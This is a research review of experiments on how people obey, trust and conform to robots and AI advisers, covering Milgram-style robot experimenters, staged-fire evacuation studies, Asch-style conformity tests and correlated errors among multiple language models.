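Chang and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole field. In the experiments they review with robot experimenters and coaches, a human researcher first had to introduce the robot in that role. When they asked viewers of their own museum videos whether the robot had the authority to make its requests, a few said it did because it represented the museum or a real human. Most said they could decide for themselves whether it had authority. Many also said they had complied because the requests were easy and reasonable, in which case the robot needed little authority.

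### Two explanations of Milgram, applied to robots

Psychologists disagree about why Milgram's participants obeyed, which matters for robots. Milgram theorized that people who enter a hierarchy can slip into an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for their actions. On this view, people obey because of the experimenter's position. The rival theory, *engaged followership*, is that people continue because they identify with the authority and believe in its goal. Vice reports that the psychologists Alex Haslam and Steven Reicher argued in 2012 that Milgram's participants believed helping science was worth the distress.

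People's responses to Milgram's four prods provide some evidence for engaged followership. "You have no other choice" is the plainest order of the four, so it should work well on people in an agentic state. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard it continued. But it always came last, so only people who had already resisted three prods heard it.

Neither theory was about machines, but each has fairly clear implications for a robot that gives orders.

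| Change to the experiment | If the agentic state explains obedience | If engaged followership explains obedience |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gives blunt orders instead of reasons | People obey at least as much | People obey less |
| Participants come to think that the research is worthless | Obedience changes little | Obedience falls sharply |
| The researcher introduces the robot as a teammate, not as the one in charge | People obey less | People obey as much or more |
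| Afterwards, participants say who was responsible | They name the robot or the researcher | More of them accept responsibility and defend the work |

The existing results lean towards engaged followership. The participant who begged Jim not to report her was thinking about the research. Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge, and Saunderson's idea of legitimacy, which includes a shared identity and a common goal, is close to Haslam and Reicher's. In the radar study, conscientious students practised longer for the robot coaches, but agreeable ones did not. Haring's team interprets this as people following their own work ethic rather than trying to avoid conflict with a robot. That analysis covers only 40 people, and the team reports no matching figures for the human coach.

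None of these studies properly tested engaged followership against the agentic state, because none varied how worthwhile the goal seemed. Both theories can also explain why people obeyed the human more than the robot in the file-renaming study. Both experimenters asked for the same data for the same purpose, so a supporter of engaged followership has to argue that people identify more easily with a human scientist. A supporter of the agentic state can argue that a plastic robot the height of a toddler doesn't look like a superior. The agentic state better explains why some people kept asking the robot for permission to leave, since someone who continued out of enthusiasm for the project wouldn't need to ask.

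If obedience depends on position, a robot without human backing could still command people who believed it held a position of authority. If obedience depends on identification, the robot would need a cause that people shared, and a higher rank would not make up for the lack of one.

### Separating the robot's authority from the researcher's

An experiment could measure the two kinds of authority by having the researcher tell some participants that the robot doesn't speak for her. Everyone would do the same tedious task. In one group, the researcher would say that the robot was running the session for her. In another, she would say that it belonged to a different project and might talk to them, but that nothing it said came from her. A third group would have a silent robot in the room and receive no prods.

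Suppose that 50% of people finished under the endorsed robot, 30% under the disowned one and 20% with no prods. Delegated authority would then account for 20 percentage points of the 50% and the robot's own influence for 10, while the other 20% would have finished anyway. Researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of delegated authority. They would need nearly 300 in each group to detect the robot's own influence, more than twenty times as many as Cormier's team had with its robot.

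It is difficult to make people believe the researcher. Participants in the file-renaming study knew they were free to quit, but many still behaved as though the robot's insistence reflected what the researchers really wanted. Researchers would have to ask participants, before revealing anything, who they thought had the power to let them leave.

Faber's experiment with the service table came close to this design by accident. The researcher had declared the study finished, and nobody endorsed the table's request, but 32 of the 44 students picked up the tablet. Some may still have connected the table with the laboratory, because the researcher had mentioned that robots moved freely around the building. The students were also doing a favour rather than obeying an order, so the experiment shows at most that a robot needs very little backing to get a small favour.

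A police robot would have delegated authority whatever such an experiment found. Drivers stop at a red light because they know that the law requires it and that an officer may fine them if they don't. People would have similar reasons to obey a robot in police markings, because it would belong to a police force whose officers had legal powers it lacked and could come if somebody ignored it. People might obey the robot almost as reliably as a constable even if it had no authority of its own.

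People's beliefs about who sent a robot matter more than its body. Someone with no police authority could get people to obey a machine by putting police markings on it, while a genuine police robot might fail to clear a street because passers-by take it for an advertisement. Delegation is also harder to judge when software chooses the orders. A person told to leave a square may assume that an officer decided she should go, when the officer only switched the robot on that morning.

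## Do people follow a robot in an emergency even when it has just been wrong?

In the best-known experiment on this question, all 26 participants followed a robot during a staged fire, although it had led half of them the wrong way a few minutes earlier. Nearly everyone also followed in later experiments with real robots and real alarms. In computer simulations, however, a robot can lose many of its followers after a mistake, especially when a crowd is running the other way. It is also harder than it seems to show that the people who followed trusted the robot too much.

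### The staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) did not tell participants that there would be an emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It took an efficient route for 13 people. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before reaching the conference room. The participants then shut the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

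Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When a participant opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and white arms for pointing. It directed her to an exit at the back of the building, though the doorway she had come in by was marked with exit signs.

Everyone followed the robot. Robinette said the team had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved untrustworthy.

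Although all 26 people followed the robot, the result is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with as many as about one person in eight not following. If each person follows with probability *p*, the chance that all 26 do is *p*²⁶, which drops below 2.5% once *p* is under about 0.87. The evidence on mistakes is weaker, because only 13 people had seen the robot go wrong. Even if an earlier mistake put off one person in ten, there would be a one-in-four chance that all 13 would follow.

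The team then tested other failures on 16 more volunteers. For some, the robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them so. For others, it was still immobilised during the emergency, or it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Government Technology reports that between 33% and 80% of people still followed the robot when it made errors during the emergency. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the sizes of two of these groups as five and six, so the percentages would fit 4 of 5 and 2 of 6. The last three rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

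| What the robot did | People who followed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Took an efficient route to the room | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Took a roundabout route to the room | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Broke down on the way to the room | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Stayed immobilised in the emergency | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| Pointed to the dark room | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |

The robot was plainly wrong when people had to decide only in the dark-room group. The popular claim that people will follow a robot into a blocked, unlit room during a fire is therefore based on about two of the six people in that group. Most of the six failed to leave by the way they had come in, so at least two neither followed the robot nor escaped. Some people in the experiment stood beside the robot.

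### Were they wrong to follow it?

A person overtrusts a robot if she underestimates how likely it is to fail or how much a failure would harm her. Wagner, who worked on the fire experiment, illustrates the risk with a game in which you lean back and hope that somebody catches you. You get 6 points if you don't lean back, 12 if you lean back and are caught, and none if you lean back and fall. Leaning back gives a higher average score only when the chance of being caught is better than one half, so someone who leans back when the chance is one in three is overtrusting.

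In the main experiment, following the robot may well have been sensible. If two exits are otherwise equally good, a person in a fire should follow the robot whenever its exit is more likely to be safe than the one she knows. The robot had gone to a wrong room and circled twice, so participants had reason to doubt its exit. But there was smoke in the hallway they had come in by, and the robot's exit at the back was a real one.

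Robinette's team had no group that met the smoke without a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have gone to the back anyway. Probably not all of them would have, since evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through. Wagner connects this habit with deadly crowding at exits, as in the Station nightclub fire of 2003, which killed 100 people. The robot overcame this strong habit, and doing so in a real building could save lives. The experiment also had no human guide who first got lost, so it can't show that people forgive a robot more readily than they forgive a person.

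Participants may also have guessed that the fire was fake. They gave it low scores for realism, although they reported more confusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers listed this as a possible explanation, along with politeness, students' trust in technology, and a belief that they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. A participant who realized the smoke was fake had judged the risk correctly and lost nothing by following the robot. Others may have been fooled and not wanted to admit it afterwards, so the realism scores don't settle how many participants believed the fire was real.

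When asked, most participants said that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. The second answer is about the people who programmed the robot. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, add that several participants mentioned the lit-up sign on the robot's side, which made it seem more legitimate to them. Few of the 26 participants had noticed the building's own exit sign, because they were looking at the robot, so most were not choosing between the two.

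The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency, according to Georgia Tech. But Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that people in a fire may also follow because they feel they have no choice. One participant in their online study reasoned that it was better to gamble on the robot belonging to the organisation than on the fire. Of the 50 participants, 47 said they would follow an unfamiliar robot, and 48 said they would if a fire marshal had deployed it. This does not show that authority is unimportant in a fire, because the first figure was already too high to rise much.

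A separate group ranked things the robot might say to persuade them. For the fire, plain repetition of the instruction got more first-place rankings than statistics, guarantees of safety or a colleague's example. Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest that where instant compliance is critical to safety, designers could deliberately pressure people so that they feel they have no choice. This might well get people out of a burning building faster, but it would also work for someone who wanted them out when there was no fire.

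### Simulated crowds and real alarms

Before the staged fire, the same researchers had run virtual evacuations. Georgia Tech notes that participants in simulations did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes, and the researchers therefore expected people to stop following a robot that made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments of this kind, in which people chose whether to use a robot's guidance in a virtual environment.

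A simulated robot could regain people's trust by apologising or promising to be a better guide next time, but only if it did so during the emergency, as they were choosing an exit. In Wagner's figures, about 70% of people trusted the robot when it spoke then, compared with about 23% when it spoke immediately after its mistake. Wagner suspects that people's memory of the experience is short. If so, the few minutes between the robot's detour and the smoke may also have made people more willing to follow it in the physical experiment.

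A real emergency usually involves other people. In 2019, Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* tested the effect of a crowd with 480 people online. A robot guided each person through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. Some people had a single robot to lead them all the way to an exit, while others saw a chain of stationary robots, each pointing to the next. In half of the conditions, a crowd of animated figures ran in the opposite direction. The table shows how many people followed the robots' directions.

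| | One robot leads, no earlier mistake | One robot leads, earlier mistake | Chain of robots, no earlier mistake | Chain of robots, earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% | 27% | 19% |
| Crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% | 2% | 3% |

When the robots formed a chain, nearly nine in ten people ran with the crowd. People followed the single robot most often when it had made no mistake. Nayyar and Wagner write that the majority preferred its guidance even with a crowd present, but only 45% followed it.

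The mistake seems to have mattered more when people had somebody else to follow. It lowered the share of people who followed the single robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by 33 when there was one. The difference between those drops could be due to chance, with about 60 people in each condition, but it fits what Robinette's participants said about the robot knowing more than they did. People who doubt a robot may still follow it if they have no better guide. The mistake was also fairly mild, since only 64% of people in a pilot rated the figure-of-eight guidance as bad.

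In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) again used a simulated crowd that moved against the robot's directions, and found that people were more inclined to follow the robot when it gave explanations. These experiments don't show whether people follow the crowd because they think it knows something or because they don't want to stand out.

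Wagner's group found high rates again when it returned to physical experiments. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), the researchers set off an unannounced smoke alarm for 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers reported that 95.28% followed, which matches 101 out of 106 people, so they probably left out six. The 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%, but it assumes that people decided independently, which those who left together can't have done entirely.

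In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a two-armed robot led each of 14 people to a room, where they sat down to read. After four minutes an alarm sounded, and the robot turned to the door and gestured for them to come. Twelve of the 14 followed it, although both exits had signs and nobody had given participants a reason to prefer one. The robot had made no mistakes beforehand, so this is evidence that people follow robots in general, but it doesn't test whether they follow one that has just been wrong.

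The physical experiments cast doubt on the simulated results. Even without a crowd or an earlier mistake, only 27% of people in the simulation followed a chain of robots and 75% followed a single one. Almost everybody followed in the physical experiments, which used both methods. If a simulation underestimates following by that much when there is no crowd, it may do the same when there is one. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, concede that a simulation may not produce the same gut reaction as an emergency. They plan physical tests in which accomplices ignore the robot. Until somebody runs those tests, the claim that people prefer to follow a crowd rather than a robot depends on simulations in which people at keyboards watched animated figures.

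Physical experiments outside this group are rare. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* cites one, by Boukas and colleagues, in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The high rates in the American experiments may therefore depend on details of their set-up, such as the robot first guiding each participant to the room. Wagner also argues that researchers can't assume laboratory findings will hold when people are in real danger, and that an evacuation robot may need a commanding presence. By contrast, *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the risk of overtrust as one reason to stop giving robots authority in evacuations and to build robots that keep out of people's way.

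### A robot at a locked door

Booth and colleagues tested for overtrust in a setting with no emergency. They parked a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories that only residents and staff could unlock, and a hidden operator had it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs on the doors told people not to admit strangers. Less than a week earlier, all students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents.

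Of 16 people who came alone, 3 let the robot in. The researchers then put a box of cookies on top and disguised it as a delivery robot from an invented company called Robot Grub, and 16 of 21 let it in. Even without the cookies, 10 of 14 groups let it in, so groups were easier to persuade than people alone.

Booth's team counts every successful entry as overtrust. That seems too broad, since it is reasonable to guess that a robot carrying a box of cookies is delivering them. The cookies worked as a disguise because they gave the robot a purpose. Without them, people often said they couldn't tell what the robot was there to do, and most of those who were alone didn't let it in. It also isn't clear that a robot is better than a person at getting into secure places. The researchers cite a US government report from 1999 and 2000 in which undercover agents got into restricted parts of airports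 by following staff in 71 of 75 attempts.

The most quoted finding is that people let the robot in even when they thought it might be carrying a bomb. People mentioned a bomb in 15 of the 72 encounters, and in 13 of those they let the robot in. Among people on their own, 7 of the 8 who mentioned a bomb helped the robot, compared with 16 of the 39 who did not. But the interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. A student asked to list her concerns may be more likely to mention a bomb than one asked why she refused, who can just say that the robot was weird. This difference in the questions could explain much of the pattern, which was not statistically significant. It is still odd that 13 individuals or groups said they had thought of a bomb and let the robot in. Booth and colleagues suggest that they may have assumed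 somebody else would deal with it.

Another experiment from the same period is closer to the fire study because the robot made mistakes first. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), had people visit a home with a companion robot that worked either properly or badly. The robot then made unusual requests, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The request itself mattered more, and Booth and colleagues note that people were less willing to do things they could not undo.

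This evidence is useful because it separates people's opinions of a robot from their compliance with it. If participants had complied only because they trusted the robot, lower ratings should have come with lower compliance. They were guests in somebody else's house, taking part in an experiment, so they may have assumed that the orange juice was part of the plan.

Researchers can establish overtrust most easily when they control how good the machine's advice is. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people on telling enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, where a robot disagreed with some of their answers at random. The disagreement carried no information, yet people often reversed their decisions about whom to kill. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. The robot only gave advice,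 so people who kept their first answer weren't disobeying it.

*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) gives less clear evidence. When a home health robot contradicted a person's memory, participants mostly assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. The study treats this as a sign of overtrust, but the assumption could be reasonable, because people forget things and a machine with a working log does not. We can't say that participants trusted the robot too much without knowing how often it is right.

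In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons. Their accounts may be accurate, but people who had given in to the robot might have explained their decisions the same way.

### Overtrust and obedience

People can overtrust a robot that has never given them instructions. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a cat with a feeding robot, which failed after several successful meals. The study counted participants as overtrusting if they had chosen to go on a jungle trip when they could have called to check on the cat.

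People can also obey a machine they don't trust. Some participants in the file-renaming study carried on even though they thought the robot might be broken. The title of a 2025 study of chatbots that gave security advice, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, describes the same state of mind.

Researchers could test whether people follow a robot in a fire because they think it knows the way or because they think it is in charge by changing what participants know. Suppose a participant can see that the back exit is locked. If she was following the robot only because she thought it knew the way, she should turn round, but if she thinks it is in charge, she may hesitate, argue or wait for new instructions. Suppose instead she learns that the robot belongs to a visiting research team and has no job in the building, but has a live map of the fire. The robot then has no authority,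 but she still has a good reason to follow it.

Robinette's main experiment could not separate these reasons, because the sign, the lights and the university's backing made the robot look both well informed and officially in charge. Real emergencies often combine them too. Wagner mentions that during the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, people were told over the public address system to return to their desks. Someone who went back might have believed that the building's managers knew more than she did, that the decision was theirs to make, or both. Accurate information about how often such announcements are wrong would help correct the first belief, but not necessarily the second.

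The people who stood beside the robot in the smoke are harder to classify, because they neither went where it pointed nor gave up on it and left. They may have been waiting for better instructions, or they may just have been confused.

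## Do groups of robots or AI systems put pressure on people to conform?

Groups of machines sway people, mostly when people are unsure of the answer. When adults can plainly see that a group of small robots is wrong, they usually stick with their own judgment, although they often give in to a group of humans who make the same mistake. Children, however, do give in to robots. Recent experiments with AI advisers and chatbots suggest that people treat agreement among machines as evidence, even when that evidence is very weak.

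In these experiments, the machines make up the crowd, and nobody gives an order. In the simulated evacuations, by contrast, many people ignored the robots and ran with a separate crowd.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed students a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Each participant sat with several accomplices posing as fellow participants, most of whom answered aloud before he did. On 12 of the 18 trials, called the critical trials, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, note that people working alone were right 99% of the time. In the group, participants gave the wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials.

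Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. With *informational* influence, a person thinks the group probably knows better. With *normative* influence, she finds it uncomfortable to disagree and wants the group to accept her. The line task mainly tests normative influence, because the right answer is easy to see. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) notes that people yielded less when they wrote their answers down privately, and much less when even one accomplice disagreed with the rest.

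A machine might influence people only through what they think it knows, because people can believe that a robot is well informed without caring whether it approves of them.

### Robots in place of the accomplices

Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, replaced the human accomplices with four Nao robots. The robots wore different outfits and played recorded human voices. Participants judged lines up to 110 centimetres long, some easy to compare and some hard, and in a separate task gave the past tense of verbs. They conformed to human accomplices but not to the robots, even on the hard lines.

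Vollmer's team copied Asch's procedure more closely. Sixty adults judged the lines alone, with three human accomplices, or with three Nao robots. With the humans, the odds of a correct answer on the critical trials fell to about a fifth of the odds for people working alone, and 83% of the wrong answers matched the group's. With the robots, people did slightly better than alone, which could easily be chance. At the low end of the 95% interval, the robots would have cut the odds of a correct answer by a little over a third. So the robots may have had a small effect, but almost certainly not one as large as the humans'.

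The set-up may have made these robots easy to ignore. Participants read on the information sheet that the study was about visual discrimination in humans and robots, so when a robot chose an obviously wrong line, they could conclude that it had poor eyesight. Vollmer and colleagues concede that they don't know how well participants thought the robots could see.

The team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at their school, about half of them with the robots. These children made more mistakes on the critical trials than children working alone, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. When the robots were right, they did no worse than children working alone, so distraction can't explain the errors. The team didn't test a group with child accomplices, because the accomplices would have had to act convincingly, so we can't tell whether children conform less to robots than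 to other children. Vollmer suggested to Bruce Bower of Science News that children may see a robot as "a social character". The team also wrote that the children may have been responding to authority the adult experimenter had given the robots, which would be another case of delegated authority.

Adults did conform in an experiment by Salomons and colleagues that used a card game with no obvious right answer. Thirty people each played with three snowman-shaped robots, 15 centimetres tall. Each round, the players chose which of six drawings best matched a word, such as "irony". Half of the participants then saw how many players had picked each drawing, and everyone could change their answer. In six of the 20 rounds, the robots all chose the same reasonable drawing, which differed from the participant's choice. Participants who saw the tally changed their answer in 29% of these rounds, compared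 with 6% for those who did not.

The 29% measures different behaviour from Asch's 37%, although the researchers call the two figures similar. Asch's participants contradicted what they could see, whereas someone torn between two drawings gives up little by joining the majority. In one of the six rounds, all the participants who saw the tally had chosen the same drawing, and none switched. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. But on a separate question, people who had seen the tally reported feeling more pressure. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a later study of 63 people by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, concluded that robots cause both informational and normative conformity.

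The card players also reacted to the robots' mistakes. If they switched and were right, they switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time, compared with 29% if they were wrong. These percentages come from only about 26 switches. By contrast, the people in the staged fire kept following a robot that had just got lost. The card players had the advantage of learning the correct answer after every round and always having their own guess to fall back on.

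Uncertainty explains much of the contrast between the card game and the line-judging task, but not all of it, because people were also unsure about the hard lines in Brandstetter's study and still ignored the robots. The card game explicitly gave players a chance to reconsider, and some of them assumed at first that robots would be good at the game. Adults probably conform to robots only when they doubt their own answer and have some reason to think the robots are competent.

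Adults sometimes conform to robots even on the line task. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment by Elson and colleagues in which 119 people judged lines in a simulated video call with seven Naos. About 48% conformed, mostly in the first half of the session, compared with 74% of Asch's participants. But conformity to humans has declined since the 1950s, so the gap between robots and humans may be smaller today than these figures suggest. *Asch Meets HRI* has no results of its own. It proposes an experiment comparing one industrial robot arm with three, and arms with humans, which would test whether the number of machines matters when they look nothing like people.

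Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, found that adults also conformed when only one member of the group was a robot. They conformed less when the robot disagreed with the group and gave the correct answer, though a human dissenter reduced conformity somewhat more.

### Moral dilemmas

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) split 165 people into four groups of roughly 41 and gave them 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The other three groups first heard answers that went against common moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard them from six human accomplices on a video call, most of whom spoke before the participant. Another heard them from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system. The third heard the same kind of voice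 add a sentence or two of reasons, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In both AI groups, the voice was a set of recordings played by a hidden person.

The researchers scored how far people's answers were from a set of predicted ones, so a lower score means more conformity. Participants also wrote an answer on an individual form after speaking.

| Source of the answers | Conformity score (lower means more) | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
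|---|---|---|
| AI, answers only | 1.56 | 0.8% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |

Giving reasons clearly made the AI more influential. Venerina and colleagues consider an AI that gives reasons to be as influential as a human majority, because the difference of 0.11 between them was not statistically significant. But the standard error was 0.15, so the humans' true advantage could be as large as 0.4, which is more than the effect of adding reasons.

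The scores rank the three sources but don't show how far any of them moved people from the answers they would have given alone, because the paper gives no score for the control group. The paper also says the predicted answers came from the control group, which would make a low score a sign of independence. The researchers presumably scored people against the scripted answers, which they had designed to oppose the control group's, but their description doesn't make this certain.

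People who agreed with the group aloud but then wrote a different answer were probably avoiding the discomfort of disagreeing. Hardly anyone did this with the AI. One participant who had heard the AI give answers without reasons said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons genuinely changed their minds. The small gap doesn't prove this by itself, because someone who ignores the AI also gives the same answer twice. But that group also conformed more, which together with the small gap suggests that the reasons persuaded some people. The experiment used only one AI, so it can't show whether several would have had more influence.

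### AI systems that agree with each other

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, directly tested the effect of the number of AI advisers. They asked 260 people to make 50 predictions each about whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. After answering, participants saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. The table shows how often they switched to the answer most of the models gave.

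| Task | 3 of 3 agree | 2 of 3 agree | 5 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | 3 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Having one model disagree with the others made people less likely to switch their answers in every task, much as a single ally reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the models were right more often when they all agreed. But on income questions where all three models were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the models were split.

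People were more accurate with three models than with one on two of the three tasks, but five models gave no significant improvement over one. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three models human faces, names and a chatty tone for another 88 people, how much people relied on the advice hardly changed. Participants in the main experiment rarely found the advice pushy, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the models probably influenced them mostly by providing information rather than through social pressure.

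People can conform to machines even when they have been told that they are machines. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 students answered quiz questions alone, then again after seeing the unanimous answers of three players labelled as bots. On general knowledge, they switched to the bots' answer 63% of the times they could, after subtracting switches the other way. On economic policy, their opinions moved 23% of the way towards the bots'. They had only ten seconds per question the second time, half as long as before, which may have made copying more attractive. When asked to describe the other players afterwards, 90% of the students didn't mention that the players were bots. The bots had nicknames and photographs of faces, and some students credited them with personalities.

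Chatbots that discuss an issue seem to exert more social pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents, which presented the same content regardless of their number. Groups of agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, and people felt more pressure to agree with them. Five agents were no more effective than three, and more people moved away from the agents' position when there were five.

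In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in group chats with three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. People changed their opinions on factual claims fastest when all three agents opposed them from the start. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their own view more firmly, a response called reactance.

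### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each adviser is right 70% of the time. If ten independent advisers all give the same answer, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If the ten are copies of one system that always give the same answer, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as for a single adviser. The other nine add no information, because they would have agreed with the first even if it was wrong. Asking one system repeatedly can help remove random errors, but not a mistake it makes every time.

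AI systems from different companies fall between these extremes. If the errors of *k* advisers have an average correlation of *r*, the advisers are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 or so items, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

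Using more accurate models doesn't solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

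People may still treat ten machines' answers as ten independent opinions because this usually works with humans, who each draw on their own observations and experience. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that users can see that AI advisers agree but not whether they reached the answer independently. Designers often make machines look more separate than they are. Vollmer's three robots had different names, voices and eye colours, but software on one laptop coordinated all their answers.

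People can treat two outputs of one AI system as confirmation of each other, even when their agreement doesn't make the system's advice more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a single AI system. Some also saw the system's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. When these two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. The habit is understandable, since outside an experiment, agreement between different kinds of evidence is often a sign that a conclusion is right.

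Software is easy to copy, and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use many agents to create an "artificial majority". A government could do this as easily as a company. Lee and Lee suggest showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources. This should help people who follow a group because they think it is well informed, since they would have reason to give ten copies no more weight than one. It may do less for someone who finds it unpleasant to disagree with ten faces, because she still has to disagree with all ten after learning that they run the same program.

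## Do people obey robots that guard, patrol or police public places?

People often obey these robots if the request is easy. In the few field experiments that measured it, between half and four fifths of passers-by did what a robot told them, although it could not punish them. There is much less evidence about real police robots. The Chinese city of Hangzhou has had 15 of them at busy junctions since May 2026. The police and the manufacturer have announced how many warnings the robots gave, but not how many people heeded them.

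We might expect people to obey robots less in public than in a laboratory, because passers-by have not volunteered for anything and can walk off. But they may believe that the robot has a real job there, and most of the requests take only a few seconds to follow.

### A guard at the door

Agrawal and Williams (2018) put a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of a main exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. They recruited nobody beforehand and had the robot deal with whoever was leaving, because they wanted to avoid a problem in the file-renaming study, where participants had sometimes treated the researcher as the real authority.

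At weekends the door opened only when someone pressed a button beside it. The robot partly blocked the door and the button, leaving enough room for a determined person to get round. When its cameras detected a face, it turned to follow that person and said in a deep voice, "This exit is closed, please use the other exit." The other exit was 30 metres away.

In the first part of the experiment, the robot only spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed. Of 37 people, 29 (78%) used the other door. In the second part, the robot had no sign. If someone kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms, moving them faster if the person approached faster. If the person backed off, it closed its arms. This time, 29 of 48 people (60%) used the other door.

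People therefore complied with the more menacing robot 18 percentage points less often, a difference that just misses statistical significance. Across both groups, 68% of people complied, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.68 × 0.32 × (1/37 + 1/48), or about 0.10. This gives a *z* of about 1.8, below the 1.96 required at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval runs from 1 point more compliance with the menacing robot to 37 points less. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 18-point difference.

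The design also had flaws that a larger sample would not have fixed. Agrawal and Williams did not assign people to the two versions at random, and on both Sundays the calmer robot came first. The robot also lost its sign when it started using its arms. People are used to believing notices on doors, so the missing sign could account for much of the drop. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that menace does not help. The menace was also mild. On a five-point scale of aggression, people rated the robot 1.7 when it only spoke and 2.4 when it moved its arms, and two people said it looked cute.

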